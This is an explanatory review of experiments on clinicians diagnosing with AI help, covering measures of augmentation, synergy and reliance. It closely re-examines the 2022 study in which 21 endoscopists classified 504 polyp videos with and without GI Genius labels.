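# Clinicians working with AI on medical diagnosis: what the experiments show, from the 2022 colonoscopy study onward

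## Basic terms and how to tell whether a clinician and an AI do better together

AI-assisted diagnosis is medical diagnosis by a clinician who has access to the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked a suspicious area, or a general practitioner types a patient's history into a chatbot and compares its list of possible diseases with their own. The clinician normally makes the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, found 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Their main subject was the interpretation of diagnostic material. The experiments compare how well the clinician and the AI do together with how well each does alone, and examine when clinicians follow wrong advice or ignore correct advice.

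In these experiments, a diagnostic task is a question whose answer can be checked, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, whether a polyp is an adenoma (a growth that can develop into cancer), or which disease explains a patient's symptoms. Researchers call the answer that counts as correct the ground truth. For a polyp, it usually comes from a pathologist who examines the removed growth under a microscope. For a written case, it is often the diagnosis that the case's author supplied and a panel of experts approved, which is a weaker standard because experts can share a mistake.

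Three percentages describe how well someone does on a yes-or-no task. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the person correctly calls diseased, specificity is the share of healthy cases they correctly call healthy, and accuracy is the share of all cases they get right. Suppose an endoscopist examines 200 polyps, of which 120 are adenomas, and recognises 108 of the adenomas and 56 of the 80 harmless polyps. The endoscopist's sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 70% and accuracy is 82%. If only 20 of the 200 polyps were adenomas, accuracy would fall to 72% at the same sensitivity and specificity, because more of the polyps would be harmless ones, which this endoscopist handles worse. Accuracy figures from two studies with different mixes of cases are therefore hard to compare. Accuracy also counts a missed adenoma and a needlessly removed harmless polyp as equal errors, although they do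 not matter equally to patients.

### Finding a lesion and naming it

Much of this research concerns colonoscopy, in which the endoscopist has two diagnostic tasks. The first is to find polyps by searching the video from a camera on a flexible tube, while guiding the tube through the large bowel, keeping track of its position and trying to bring the whole lining into view. The second is to judge from a polyp's appearance what kind it is, before any laboratory test. This judgement is called optical diagnosis. Software can help with both tasks. Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the video in real time and draws a coloured box around anything that resembles a polyp. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) adds a label, such as "adenoma" or "non-adenoma".

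The two kinds of software address different human weaknesses. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, endoscopists in routine practice miss between 20% and 26% of adenomas. Introzzi, Zonca and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing human-AI collaboration*, attribute part of the problem to eyesight. People can identify complex objects only within about 2.5 degrees around the point they are looking at, or a patch about 4.4 centimetres wide on a screen one metre away, and they remember poorly which patches they have already searched. A box in a colour that never occurs in the bowel is noticeable even at the edge of vision, but it no longer helps once the endoscopist is looking at the polyp. The endoscopist then has to decide which of two or more names applies to the polyp, and the other kind of software suggests a label as a second opinion, which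 the endoscopist can accept or reject.

Success is also measured differently in the two tasks. Researchers can compute accuracy for naming because every removed polyp has a laboratory result. They can't do this for finding, because nobody has a complete list of the polyps in a living patient. Trials therefore often report the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, or they repeat the examination and count what the second one finds.

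### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose that doctors diagnose 77% of cases correctly on their own and 82% with an AI's help. The AI has made the doctors more accurate, but to tell whether the doctors have improved on the AI, we also need to know how accurate it is on its own. If the AI alone is right in 75% of cases, the two together do better than either does alone. If it is right in 85%, the doctors still benefited from its help, but they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting its diagnosis every time.

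In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gave the two outcomes their common names. Human augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy, which many authors call "complementarity", means that the human with AI does better than either alone. Testing for synergy requires measuring the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the two together on comparable cases with the same scoring rule. A study without an AI-alone arm can establish augmentation but not synergy, however large the improvement. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that such studies are common.

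Not everyone thinks it matters when a study leaves out the AI-alone arm. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* holds that the relevant question for practice is whether physicians supported by AI outperform physicians working alone, since regulators require human oversight and the software's role is to support a decision. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a product, because a doctor will be legally in charge either way. It is also an easy test to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can do better than they would alone by accepting its advice every time. This leaves open why the person should take part at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. Anyone who defends human oversight on the ground that doctors catch the machine's mistakes is claiming synergy, and needs to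 measure how the AI performs alone to support that claim.

In some settings, the AI cannot be tested alone. In live colonoscopy, for example, software that marks polyps (CADe) cannot steer the camera, so trials can only compare endoscopists with and without it. Where the AI can be tested alone, the result of the comparison is specific to the conditions tested. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one interaction, relative to a task, a dataset and a protocol for combining the human's and the AI's opinions. A device that shows synergy with trainees on difficult polyps may show none with experts on ordinary ones.

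### Following too much and following too little

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement was, or would have been, right. Under-reliance means keeping one's own wrong judgement when the AI is right. These terms describe what happened on a case, while automation bias and algorithm aversion describe attitudes that may lie behind it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own evaluation. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research, from which it passed into medicine. Automation bias can produce errors of commission, where the clinician acts on a false alarm, and errors of omission, where the clinician does nothing because the software flagged nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a distrust that leads people to disregard the machine even when its output is informative.

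Studies don't all define over-reliance this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance and found that ten used an older convention, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person would have been wrong anyway. The narrower definition, which excludes those cases, requires knowing what the person thought beforehand, so 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Only two of the experiments tested people with expertise in the task or in AI, and the rest tested novices, so their findings about how people treat advice may not apply to a radiologist with twenty years of practice.

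Two rates measure how well clinicians rely on an AI, using only cases where the two initially disagree and one of them is right. Uptake of correct advice is how often the clinician switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and the clinician was initially wrong. Resistance to wrong advice is how often the clinician keeps their own answer when the AI is wrong and the clinician was initially right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, calling them "relative positive AI reliance" and "relative positive self-reliance". Counting how often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, is not enough, because someone who always agrees with a good system and someone who agrees only when it is right will both have high agreement.

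### An accounting of 1,000 cases

We can use these two rates to work out exactly what a pair must do to beat the AI. The numbers below are hypothetical, though the accuracies of 77% and 85% resemble those reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) for endoscopists and for software when it gave a definite answer. In this example, a clinician and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases independently.

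| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 690 | 80 | 770 |
| Clinician wrong | 160 | 70 | 230 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The clinician alone scores 77% and the AI alone 85%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 690 + 160 + 80 = 930 cases, or 93%, but would still miss the remaining 70, because neither the clinician nor the AI gets those right.

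Now the clinician sees the AI's opinion and decides again. Assume that nothing changes where the two agree: the 690 stay right and the 70 stay wrong. Everything then depends on the 240 disagreements, and the pair's score is

690 + (uptake × 160) + (resistance × 80).

To beat the AI, this sum must exceed 850. Subtracting 690 from both sides and rearranging gives the condition

resistance × 80 > (1 − uptake) × 160.

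The left side is the number of AI errors the clinician corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the clinician rejects. The pair beats the AI only if the left side is larger. With an uptake of 65%, the clinician rejects 56 correct suggestions, so they must keep their own answer in more than 56 of the 80 cases where the AI is wrong, a resistance above 70%.

Beating the clinician's own score of 770 is far easier. An uptake of 65% adds 104 correct answers. Even if the clinician then gave up all 80 of their correct answers on cases the AI got wrong, they would finish at 794, which is 24 more than they got alone. Augmentation is therefore a poor guide to whether people use advice with judgement.

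| Behaviour when clinician and AI disagree | Uptake | Resistance | Correct of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 770 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 810 |
| Takes most good advice, resists half the bad | 65% | 50% | 834 |
| Takes most good advice, resists most of the bad | 65% | 70% | 850 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 850 |
| Discriminates well | 80% | 80% | 882 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 100% | 100% | 930 |

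If uptake is 50% or less, even perfect resistance cannot bring the total above 850, because the clinician has lost at least 80 correct answers and can gain at most 80 by rejecting bad advice. A clinician who accepts advice at the same rate whether it is good or bad cannot pass 850 either. Always accepting it gives 850, and accepting it less often gives a lower total. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, will not produce synergy by itself, because they need some ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

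Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the same condition in general form and apply it to counts from seven clinical studies. They found synergy in three: a spinal X-ray study, an endoscopic rating of ulcerative colitis, and the colonoscopy study by Reverberi and colleagues, where the result depends on how the software's undecided outputs are scored. In the four studies without synergy (knee scans, heart tracings and two other endoscopic tasks), the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it, but their counts fit a different explanation. Rates calculated from the published table show that clinicians in those four studies corrected most of the AI errors they were in a position to correct (resistance was 85% to 91%).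 They did worse than the AI because they kept so many of their own errors (uptake was only 16% to 41%). Committing to an answer first may have encouraged this, and the AI in all four studies was simulated, so the results don't prove that doctors in clinics keep their errors as often. They do show that a clinician working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone without trusting it too much.

The same counts can be used to check the assumption that the final answer doesn't change when the clinician and the AI agree. In five of the seven studies, it changed in about 2% of agreed cases or fewer. The spinal X-ray study was an exception, with changes in 26 of 191 agreed cases. The assumption is therefore usually a fair approximation for a yes-or-no label on an image.

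It is less safe when there are many possible answers and the AI can hold a conversation. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish between the gain from picking the better of two answers and the gain from an exchange that produces an answer neither side had. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, an AI finds no cancer, and by pooling their information they correctly diagnose a benign tumour. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which studied people answering questions with the help of language models, found that users improved over their solo results even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In medicine this second gain may be small. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a language model (an AI that reads and writes text) on 40 cases, and counted a group of physicians as right on a case when more than half of its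 answers were correct. Before assistance, the model, the senior physicians and the less experienced physicians all got the same four cases wrong, and after assistance the number fell to three.

Those 40 cases also show how little room there can be for synergy. The model was right on 36 and the senior physicians on 23, all of which the model also got right. The "only the clinician right" cell was therefore empty, and even a perfect chooser between the two answers would have scored no better than the model. With the model's help, the senior physicians got 33 right, which is a large augmentation but still below the model's score alone.

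### How to weigh two opinions

A clinician who disagrees with an AI can decide whom to believe by using Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Each opinion counts as evidence, and its weight depends on how often opinions of that kind turn out to be right. Introzzi and colleagues illustrate this with two friends guessing the attendance at a ceremony. One says about 50 and the other about 70. If they are equally good at this, the best estimate is 60. If the second friend adds that she more or less counted, the estimate should move towards 70.

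For a diagnosis with two options, the calculation uses odds. Suppose that both options are equally likely at the start, that each party is as accurate on one option as on the other, and that their errors are independent. An AI with 85% accuracy is right at odds of 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. A clinician with 77% accuracy is right at odds of 77 to 23, or 3.3 to 1. If they agree, multiplying their odds gives about 19 to 1, a 95% probability that they are right. If they disagree, dividing the AI's odds by the clinician's gives 1.7 to 1, a 63% probability that the AI is right.

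A clinician who knew only these overall figures should side with the AI in every disagreement, and would get exactly 850 of the 1,000 cases right. Doing better requires knowing more about the case at hand. Suppose the software's label flickers between frames, and such unsteady labels are right only 65% of the time. The AI's odds of being right drop to 1.9 to 1, while the clinician's stay at 3.3 to 1, so when the two disagree, the clinician is right with a probability of 64%. A clinician who makes this adjustment well should show both high resistance and high uptake, keeping their own diagnosis when they are sure or the software's label is unsteady, and accepting the AI's when the reverse is true. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a formal model for combining human and machine classifications by their confidence. People who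 do this in their heads tend to overrate their own chance of being right, which Introzzi and colleagues call ego bias, and may have little idea when an AI is likely to fail.

All of this becomes less valuable as the two parties' mistakes overlap. If the accuracies stayed at 77% and 85% but the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 35 cases (23% of 15% of 1,000), the clinician alone would be right on about 115, and a perfect chooser would get about 965 right. In the illustration, both are wrong on 70, the clinician alone is right on 80, and a perfect chooser gets 930 right. If the clinician missed everything the AI misses, both would be wrong on 150, the clinician alone would be right on none, and a perfect chooser would get 850 right, the same as the AI by itself. Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. A shared verdict is right 95% of the time with independent errors,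 but 91% of the time in the illustration (690 of 760 cases). Formal models can allow for overlap, and the one in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does so with a term, learned from data, for the correlation between human and machine.

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons to expect the overlap to be incomplete. The parties may have different information, as when a radiologist has met the patient and the software has only the scan, and they may process the same information differently. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured the overlap on more than 2,000 written cases. When a language model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The physicians had not seen the model's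 answers, and a formula rather than a doctor combined the lists. The result shows that combining the two could improve accuracy, but the study did not test whether doctors would achieve that improvement by looking at the model's list.

### What different study designs can show

Researchers have used several designs to study these questions, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from comparing results across designs. A reader study has clinicians judge stored images or videos whose true diagnosis is known. This design best suits the accounting above, because every reader can judge the same cases with and without help and the AI can judge them alone. But it is artificial, because researchers usually enrich the set with diseased cases, since a realistic sample would contain too few, and readers know that no patient will suffer from a mistake. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues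 (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six lesion-enriched studies to see how detection changes during a single reading session. Such changes can be mistaken for an effect of the AI if the aided cases always come first or last. Some reader studies also invent the AI's advice to control when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that one such experiment measures how people respond to supposed algorithmic advice, and that its figures do not transfer directly to a working product.

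Vignette trials are like reader studies but use written patient cases instead of images, so they suit language models. Whoever writes a vignette decides which facts matter and includes them, so the doctor doesn't have to draw them out of a patient.

Trials with patients are much less artificial, but the outcome they can feasibly measure is seldom the one that matters. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cautions that the extra adenomas found with CADe have often been very small, and that a higher detection rate does not automatically mean fewer cancers. The problem extends well beyond colonoscopy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies usually measured short-term performance on a task, and seldom what happened to patients or health systems. Some trials are pragmatic, meaning that they run under ordinary working conditions with few special controls, so their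 results are closer to what a clinic could expect.

Studies that observe a clinic before and after it adopts a tool come closest to daily work. They are the natural way to look for slow effects such as deskilling, a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI. But without random assignment, anything else that changed in the same months could also explain the result. Pooled analyses combine many studies and can reveal patterns too faint for a single study to detect. They have the same weaknesses as the studies they combine, and an average over different tasks, tools and readers may not hold for any particular one.

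| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Augmentation and, with an AI-alone arm, synergy; uptake and resistance if readers also answer unaided | Behaviour under real workload and real consequences; benefit to patients |
| Vignette trial | The same, for reasoning from a written history | Skill at obtaining the history; benefit to patients |
| Patient trial | Whether offering the tool changes what clinicians find or do in actual care | Usually synergy, for lack of an AI-alone arm; long-term health, unless follow-up is long |
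| Before-and-after observation | Results in routine use; slow changes in habits and skills | That the tool caused the change |
| Pooled analysis | Average effects and the conditions under which they vary | More than the included studies measured; what to expect of one tool in one clinic |

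## The 2022 colonoscopy study: 21 endoscopists and 504 polyp videos

In September 2022, Reverberi and colleagues published an experiment in *Scientific Reports* in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 videos of polyps twice, first without an AI's diagnosis and then with it. The experiment tested optical diagnosis, although readers often take it for a trial of polyp detection. Even *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis that uses its data, at one point describes the task as detecting lesions. In both sessions, software had already found the polyp and drawn a green box around it, and only the second session added a label giving the software's diagnosis. The researchers did not randomise patients, and the colonoscopies were over before the endoscopists saw the videos.

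According to the paper's abstract, the endoscopists and the AI together outperformed both the endoscopists alone and the AI alone. The evidence that the combination outperformed the endoscopists alone is fairly good. Whether it outperformed the AI alone depends on how one scores the polyps for which the AI gave no definite answer.

### The videos and the software

The videos came from a study called CHANGE, which recorded colonoscopies at a single centre between May and July 2021. Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues (2022) describe the recordings and the software in detail in *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps*. Each clip showed one polyp, from a few seconds before it came into view until its removal. The team counted 513 usable polyps, of which 198 were adenomas. Reverberi and colleagues used 504 clips from the same source and treated the pathologist's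 diagnosis as correct.

The software was GI Genius v3.0, which Cosmo AI developed and Medtronic distributes. It combines detection (CADe) with diagnosis (CADx). When it detects a polyp, a neural network analyses that part of the image and scores the probability that the polyp is an adenoma from 0 to 1. A second network grades how clearly the frame shows the polyp, and a tracking algorithm matches the polyp from one frame to the next. The screen displays "analysing" until the software has collected enough frames. From then on, within a moving window of time, the software counts the clear frames whose scores lean decisively towards adenoma or non-adenoma. If a majority of the usable frames point to one of these, it displays that label. Otherwise it displays "no-prediction".

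The label can therefore change from moment to moment as the camera moves, and it stays on the screen only while most of the recent usable frames agree. Reverberi and colleagues think the endoscopists used how steady the label was as a confidence gauge, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

### What the endoscopists did

Ten of the endoscopists were experts, with at least five years of colonoscopy experience and experience of optical diagnosis under special lighting. The other eleven had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. The endoscopists worked in Austria, Israel, Japan, Portugal and Spain, and watched the clips on a website at their own pace.

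In the first session, the endoscopists classified each polyp as an adenoma, a hyperplastic polyp (a usually harmless growth), a sessile serrated lesion, a carcinoma or "uncertain", and rated their confidence from very low to very high. They received no feedback. In the second session, they did the same with the AI's label on the screen, and also reported what they took the AI's overall opinion to be and how confident it seemed. The researchers divided the clips into six batches of 84, and every endoscopist viewed each batch without the label at least two weeks before viewing it with the label. The researchers publicly registered their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

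For scoring, the researchers grouped adenomas and carcinomas as "adenoma", and hyperplastic polyps and sessile serrated lesions as "non-adenoma". The software uses the same two categories, so the comparison is fair. But sessile serrated lesions can also develop into cancer, and an endoscopist who mistook one for a harmless hyperplastic polyp was still marked correct. Accuracy in this study therefore measures only roughly how well people tell dangerous polyps from harmless ones.

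The pathologist's diagnosis may also be wrong. Biffi and colleagues tested the software and 21 unaided endoscopists on the 513 clips, and found 15 polyps on which the software and every endoscopist disagreed with the pathologist. Eleven of these were five millimetres or smaller. The researchers suspect that tissue was mishandled in some cases, since very small specimens are difficult to retrieve and process. If the pathologist was wrong about all 15, the software and every endoscopist were about three percentage points more accurate than reported. Comparisons between them would hardly change, because the correction would be the same for all of them.

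### The four main results

The researchers reported their main results as odds ratios. An endoscopist who is right 80% of the time has 4 to 1 odds of being right. The odds ratio divides the odds in the second session by the odds in the first, so a value of 1 means no change. The table gives each ratio with its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | What it compares between sessions | All 21 | Experts | Non-experts |
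|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Odds of agreeing with the AI | 3.05 (2.76–3.39) | 2.88 (2.48–3.34) | 3.20 (2.80–3.65) |
| Accuracy | Odds of being right, all polyps | 1.39 (1.28–1.51) | 1.15 (1.01–1.30) | 1.61 (1.44–1.79) |
| Effectiveness | Odds of being right where the AI was right | 3.48 (3.07–3.98) | 3.22 (2.64–3.93) | 3.65 (3.11–4.28) |
| Safety | Odds of being right where the AI was wrong | 0.54 (0.48–0.62) | 0.45 (0.37–0.54) | 0.63 (0.54–0.75) |

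The endoscopists moved towards the AI's opinion and became more accurate overall. Reverberi and colleagues compared the effects of correct and wrong labels. A correct label improved the endoscopists' odds of being right by a factor of 3.48, while a wrong label worsened them by a factor of 1.85 (1 divided by the safety figure).

The paper's explanation of the accuracy result is misleading. According to the paper, for "every five lesions" the endoscopists diagnosed correctly without AI, they diagnosed seven correctly with it. Seven divided by five is 1.4, which is roughly the odds ratio, not the ratio of correct diagnoses. The average endoscopist diagnosed about 387 polyps correctly without AI, so an increase from five to seven would mean about 542 correct diagnoses, more than the 504 polyps in the study. Accuracy actually rose from 76.8% to 80.2%, or to about 404 correct diagnoses, which is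 5.2 with AI for every five without it.

The odds ratio of 1.39 is larger than the 1.22 we get from the overall percentages. The researchers' statistical model accounts for differences in polyp difficulty and endoscopist skill, and estimates the change in odds for a given endoscopist facing a given polyp. Many polyps were so easy, or so deceptive, that a sizeable change in the odds hardly altered how many people got them right, and these polyps lower the ratio for the whole set. Both ratios are legitimate, but the 3.4 percentage points are more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many more polyps its doctors would diagnose correctly.

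The endoscopists seem to have been selective about which AI advice they followed. For comparison, suppose someone can't tell good advice from bad. Without help, this person correctly diagnoses 88% of the polyps on which the AI is right and 40% of those on which it is wrong (invented but plausible figures). After seeing the AI's label, they adopt it in half of all disagreements, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy would rise to 94% on the first set of polyps and fall to 20% on the second, which gives an effectiveness of 2.1 and a safety of 0.38. The real endoscopists gained more from correct labels (3.48) and lost less to wrong ones (0.54). With these starting accuracies, no single rate of adopting the AI's label could produce both of their results.

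The endoscopists were still not very well protected from the AI's mistakes. For an endoscopist who correctly diagnoses half of the polyps that the AI gets wrong when working without it, a safety ratio of 0.54 means a fall to 35% with the AI. The researchers had predicted only that the ratio would stay above 0.3, which for the same endoscopist means anything above 23%. The paper calls the use of AI "safe" in this sense, which allows for a good deal of harm on the polyps that the AI gets wrong. The overall result was positive partly because such polyps were uncommon.

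### How the endoscopists used confidence

To explain this selectivity, Reverberi and colleagues examined the confidence ratings. The first three columns of figures below show how often the endoscopists and the AI were right at each level of confidence. The AI's confidence is the endoscopists' estimate of it. The last two columns show how often endoscopists who had disagreed with the AI switched to its diagnosis, first by their own confidence in session 1 and then by their estimate of the AI's confidence.

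| Confidence | Endoscopist right, session 1 | Endoscopist right, session 2 | AI right | Switched, by own confidence | Switched, by AI's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 54% | 67% | 70% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 68% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 84% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 88% | 91% | 60% | 89% |

The endoscopists had a fair idea of when they or the AI were likely to be right. They acted on this, switching more often when the AI seemed confident and less often when they had been very sure themselves. The switching rate rose from 28% to 89% with the AI's apparent confidence, but varied only between 60% and 74% with their own.

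Reverberi and colleagues call this weighing of the two opinions "Bayesian-like". The results in the table go in the direction that term implies, but they can't show that the weighing was close to ideal, because the table treats the two kinds of confidence separately. To judge that, we would need to know what endoscopists did with each combination, such as a high-confidence AI label that contradicted a diagnosis they were confident in.

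The AI also made the endoscopists more confident. They gave 2,241 answers with very high confidence in the first session and 3,094 in the second. Very confident answers were more often correct in the second session, so the extra confidence was largely justified. But because there were so many more of them, the number of very confident mistakes rose slightly, from about 329 to about 365. These could be the most troublesome errors in a clinic, since a doctor who feels certain has little reason to check.

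The software displayed no confidence score and gave no reasons for its labels. The researchers had given the endoscopists a general warning about its accuracy, but the warning did not identify which labels to doubt. According to Reverberi and colleagues, the endoscopists judged when to trust the AI by how long the same label persisted and how often "no-prediction" appeared, much as they might notice a colleague hesitating. Introzzi and colleagues, in a later review that Reverberi co-wrote, give the same explanation and emphasize the label's stability over time. In the 2022 paper, Reverberi and colleagues advise manufacturers to make the device's confidence in each case easy to read, and suggest that this may matter more than explaining how the AI reached its answer.

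The explanation is plausible given how the software works, but the experiment didn't test it. All 21 endoscopists saw the same flickering display, and none saw a steady label or one with an explanation. Their ratings of the AI's confidence are also difficult to interpret because they gave them in the same session as they accepted or rejected its diagnosis. Someone who had just rejected a label may have been inclined to rate the AI's confidence as low. An endoscopist who noticed that a polyp looked unusual might also have guessed that the AI would be less reliable on it, without paying attention to the flicker. Experiments that vary the display are better suited to separating these possibilities.

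### Why experts resisted wrong advice less

The non-experts benefited much more. The AI raised their odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.61, compared with a factor of 1.15 for the experts, for which the interval only just excludes 1. Introzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on experts was small and that the study's high statistical power made it detectable. The experts had less to gain from the AI, which scored 84.8% under ordinary white light in the tests by Biffi and colleagues. In those tests, unaided experts were right on 82.2% of the polyps they classified and unaided non-experts on 74.9%. With the AI's help, the non-experts in the 2022 study performed about as well as the experts did without it.

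Wrong labels hurt the experts more, with a safety ratio of 0.45 against 0.63 for the non-experts. This is more surprising, because experience might be expected to make a bad suggestion easier to spot. Overconfidence in the AI doesn't explain the difference, because both groups rated the AI as slightly more confident than themselves, by about the same margin. The experts were less confident than the non-experts in both their own diagnoses and the AI's.

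The experts were more willing than the non-experts to go along when the AI wrongly labelled a polyp an adenoma. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to caution. An endoscopist who mistakes an adenoma for a harmless polyp may leave it to grow, whereas one who makes the opposite mistake removes a polyp that could have stayed. In the second session, the experts' sensitivity improved but their specificity didn't, while the non-experts improved on both.

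This explanation fits the pattern well, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. If it is right, the safety ratio exaggerates the clinical harm to the experts' patients, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. About three-fifths of the polyps in the source recordings were not adenomas, so caution could often lower an endoscopist's score. But optical diagnosis is partly meant to let doctors leave harmless polyps alone, and an expert who accepts every suggestion of "adenoma" loses some of that benefit.

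### Did the endoscopists and the AI beat the AI alone?

None of the four odds ratios answers this question, because they all compare the endoscopists with themselves. The abstract claims that the "hybrid team" outperformed both the endoscopists and the AI, but the discussion section's summary of the effect on accuracy says only that the teams did better than the endoscopists alone.

The comparison needs a figure for the AI's accuracy, and the paper gives four, which differ in how they treat undecided outputs and in who or what interprets the display. On average, the endoscopists reported that the AI's opinion was uncertain, or that they hadn't noticed it, for about 71 of the 504 polyps. An algorithm that interpreted the same output left only about 31 undecided. The table below shows the AI's accuracy as read by the endoscopists and by the algorithm, under three scoring rules. We calculated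 the middle row, and the 81.8% in the top row, from the paper's published figures.

| Undecided answers are | AI alone, as endoscopists read it | AI alone, as an algorithm read it | Endoscopists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84.9% | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| Half right, as if by coin toss | 80.0% | 82.4% | 81.2% |
| Errors | 72.9% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

If undecided answers count as errors, the endoscopists with AI score higher than the AI alone, by seven points or by less than one. If undecided answers are left out, the AI alone scores about three points higher. Under the coin-toss rule, which one scores higher depends on who was reading the display.

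Counting "no-prediction" as an error seems harsh, since the developers built the device to abstain when the images are unclear. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, which tested AI labels without an endoscopist's input, also reports a high rate of "no-prediction" outputs. But leaving these polyps out favors the AI, because it removes about 71 polyps per endoscopist from the AI's score, many of them probably difficult, and only about 10 from each endoscopist's own score.

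A fairer comparison would cover only the polyps for which the endoscopists read a definite answer from the AI. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on these, but its totals narrow it down. In the second session, the endoscopists got about 8,483 of 10,584 diagnoses right. They read a definite answer from the AI in 9,086 of those cases, and it was right in about 7,718. If the endoscopists had matched the AI there, they would have been right in only about 765 of the other 1,498 cases, or 51%. They probably did better than that on those undecided cases, because their answers in that session were right 68% of the time at low confidence and 54% at very low confidence. That means they probably did worse than the AI when it gave a definite answer.

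The same arithmetic applies to a simple rule in which the endoscopist accepts every definite label from the AI and otherwise uses their own unaided diagnosis. This rule would beat the endoscopists' actual score of 80.2% if their unaided diagnoses were right on more than 51% of the undecided polyps. In the first session, even the answers they gave with very low confidence were right 64% of the time, and at that rate the rule would score 82%. This is an estimate, and someone with the study's open data could calculate the exact figure. It suggests that the endoscopists' main advantage over the AI was that they could diagnose the polyps on which it abstained. That was a real contribution, but when the AI gave a definite label, they probably rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

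The authors could best support a stronger claim with an analysis that keeps undecided cases without counting them as wrong. They converted each endoscopist's answer into a score from 1 (almost certainly not an adenoma) to 9 (almost certainly an adenoma), with 5 for uncertain. These scores can be used to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how sensitivity trades off against specificity as the threshold for calling something an adenoma moves. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen adenoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-adenoma. The paper's ROC curves are in an appendix, and the main text doesn't use them to compare the endoscopists with the AI. Biffi and colleagues report areas of 0.865 for the AI under white light, 0.855 for experts and 0.777 for non-experts, but the endoscopists in that study had no AI assistance.

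### A re-analysis that kept the AI's opinion hidden

Berger and colleagues used the open data to ask whether showing endoscopists the AI's opinion was the best way to use it. They simulated a procedure in which an endoscopist and the AI each make a diagnosis without knowing the other's. If they agree, their diagnosis stands. If they disagree, a second endoscopist, who also hasn't seen the AI's opinion, breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues used the endoscopists' unaided answers from the first session as their votes and simulated every possible pairing of endoscopists.

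Among experts, this procedure was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the aided diagnoses from the second session, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.5. Among non-experts, the advantage was 1.1 points, with an interval that includes zero. The scoring probably worked against the procedure, because Berger and colleagues counted an undecided output from the AI as a vote for the wrong diagnosis, whereas a real clinic would ignore it. However, the procedure required a second endoscopist for about 20% of polyps among the experts and 25% among the non-experts, so part of the improvement may come from consulting another doctor.

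### The fixed order and the setting

All the endoscopists saw the videos first without the AI's label and then with it, so anything else that changed between the sessions could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. They might have remembered some polyps, become used to the task or started judging more consistently. The gap of at least two weeks and the lack of feedback make large effects from these changes unlikely. But no control group watched the videos twice without the label, so the size of these effects is unknown, and a small one would be enough to explain the experts' gain.

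Practice could also make the endoscopists look better than they were at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who improved through practice between sessions would get more polyps right whether or not the AI was right about them, which would raise both effectiveness and safety. The harm from wrong labels would then be greater than the safety ratio suggests. But practice can't easily explain why the endoscopists got worse on the polyps that the AI got wrong, and this is the clearest sign that the labels changed their minds.

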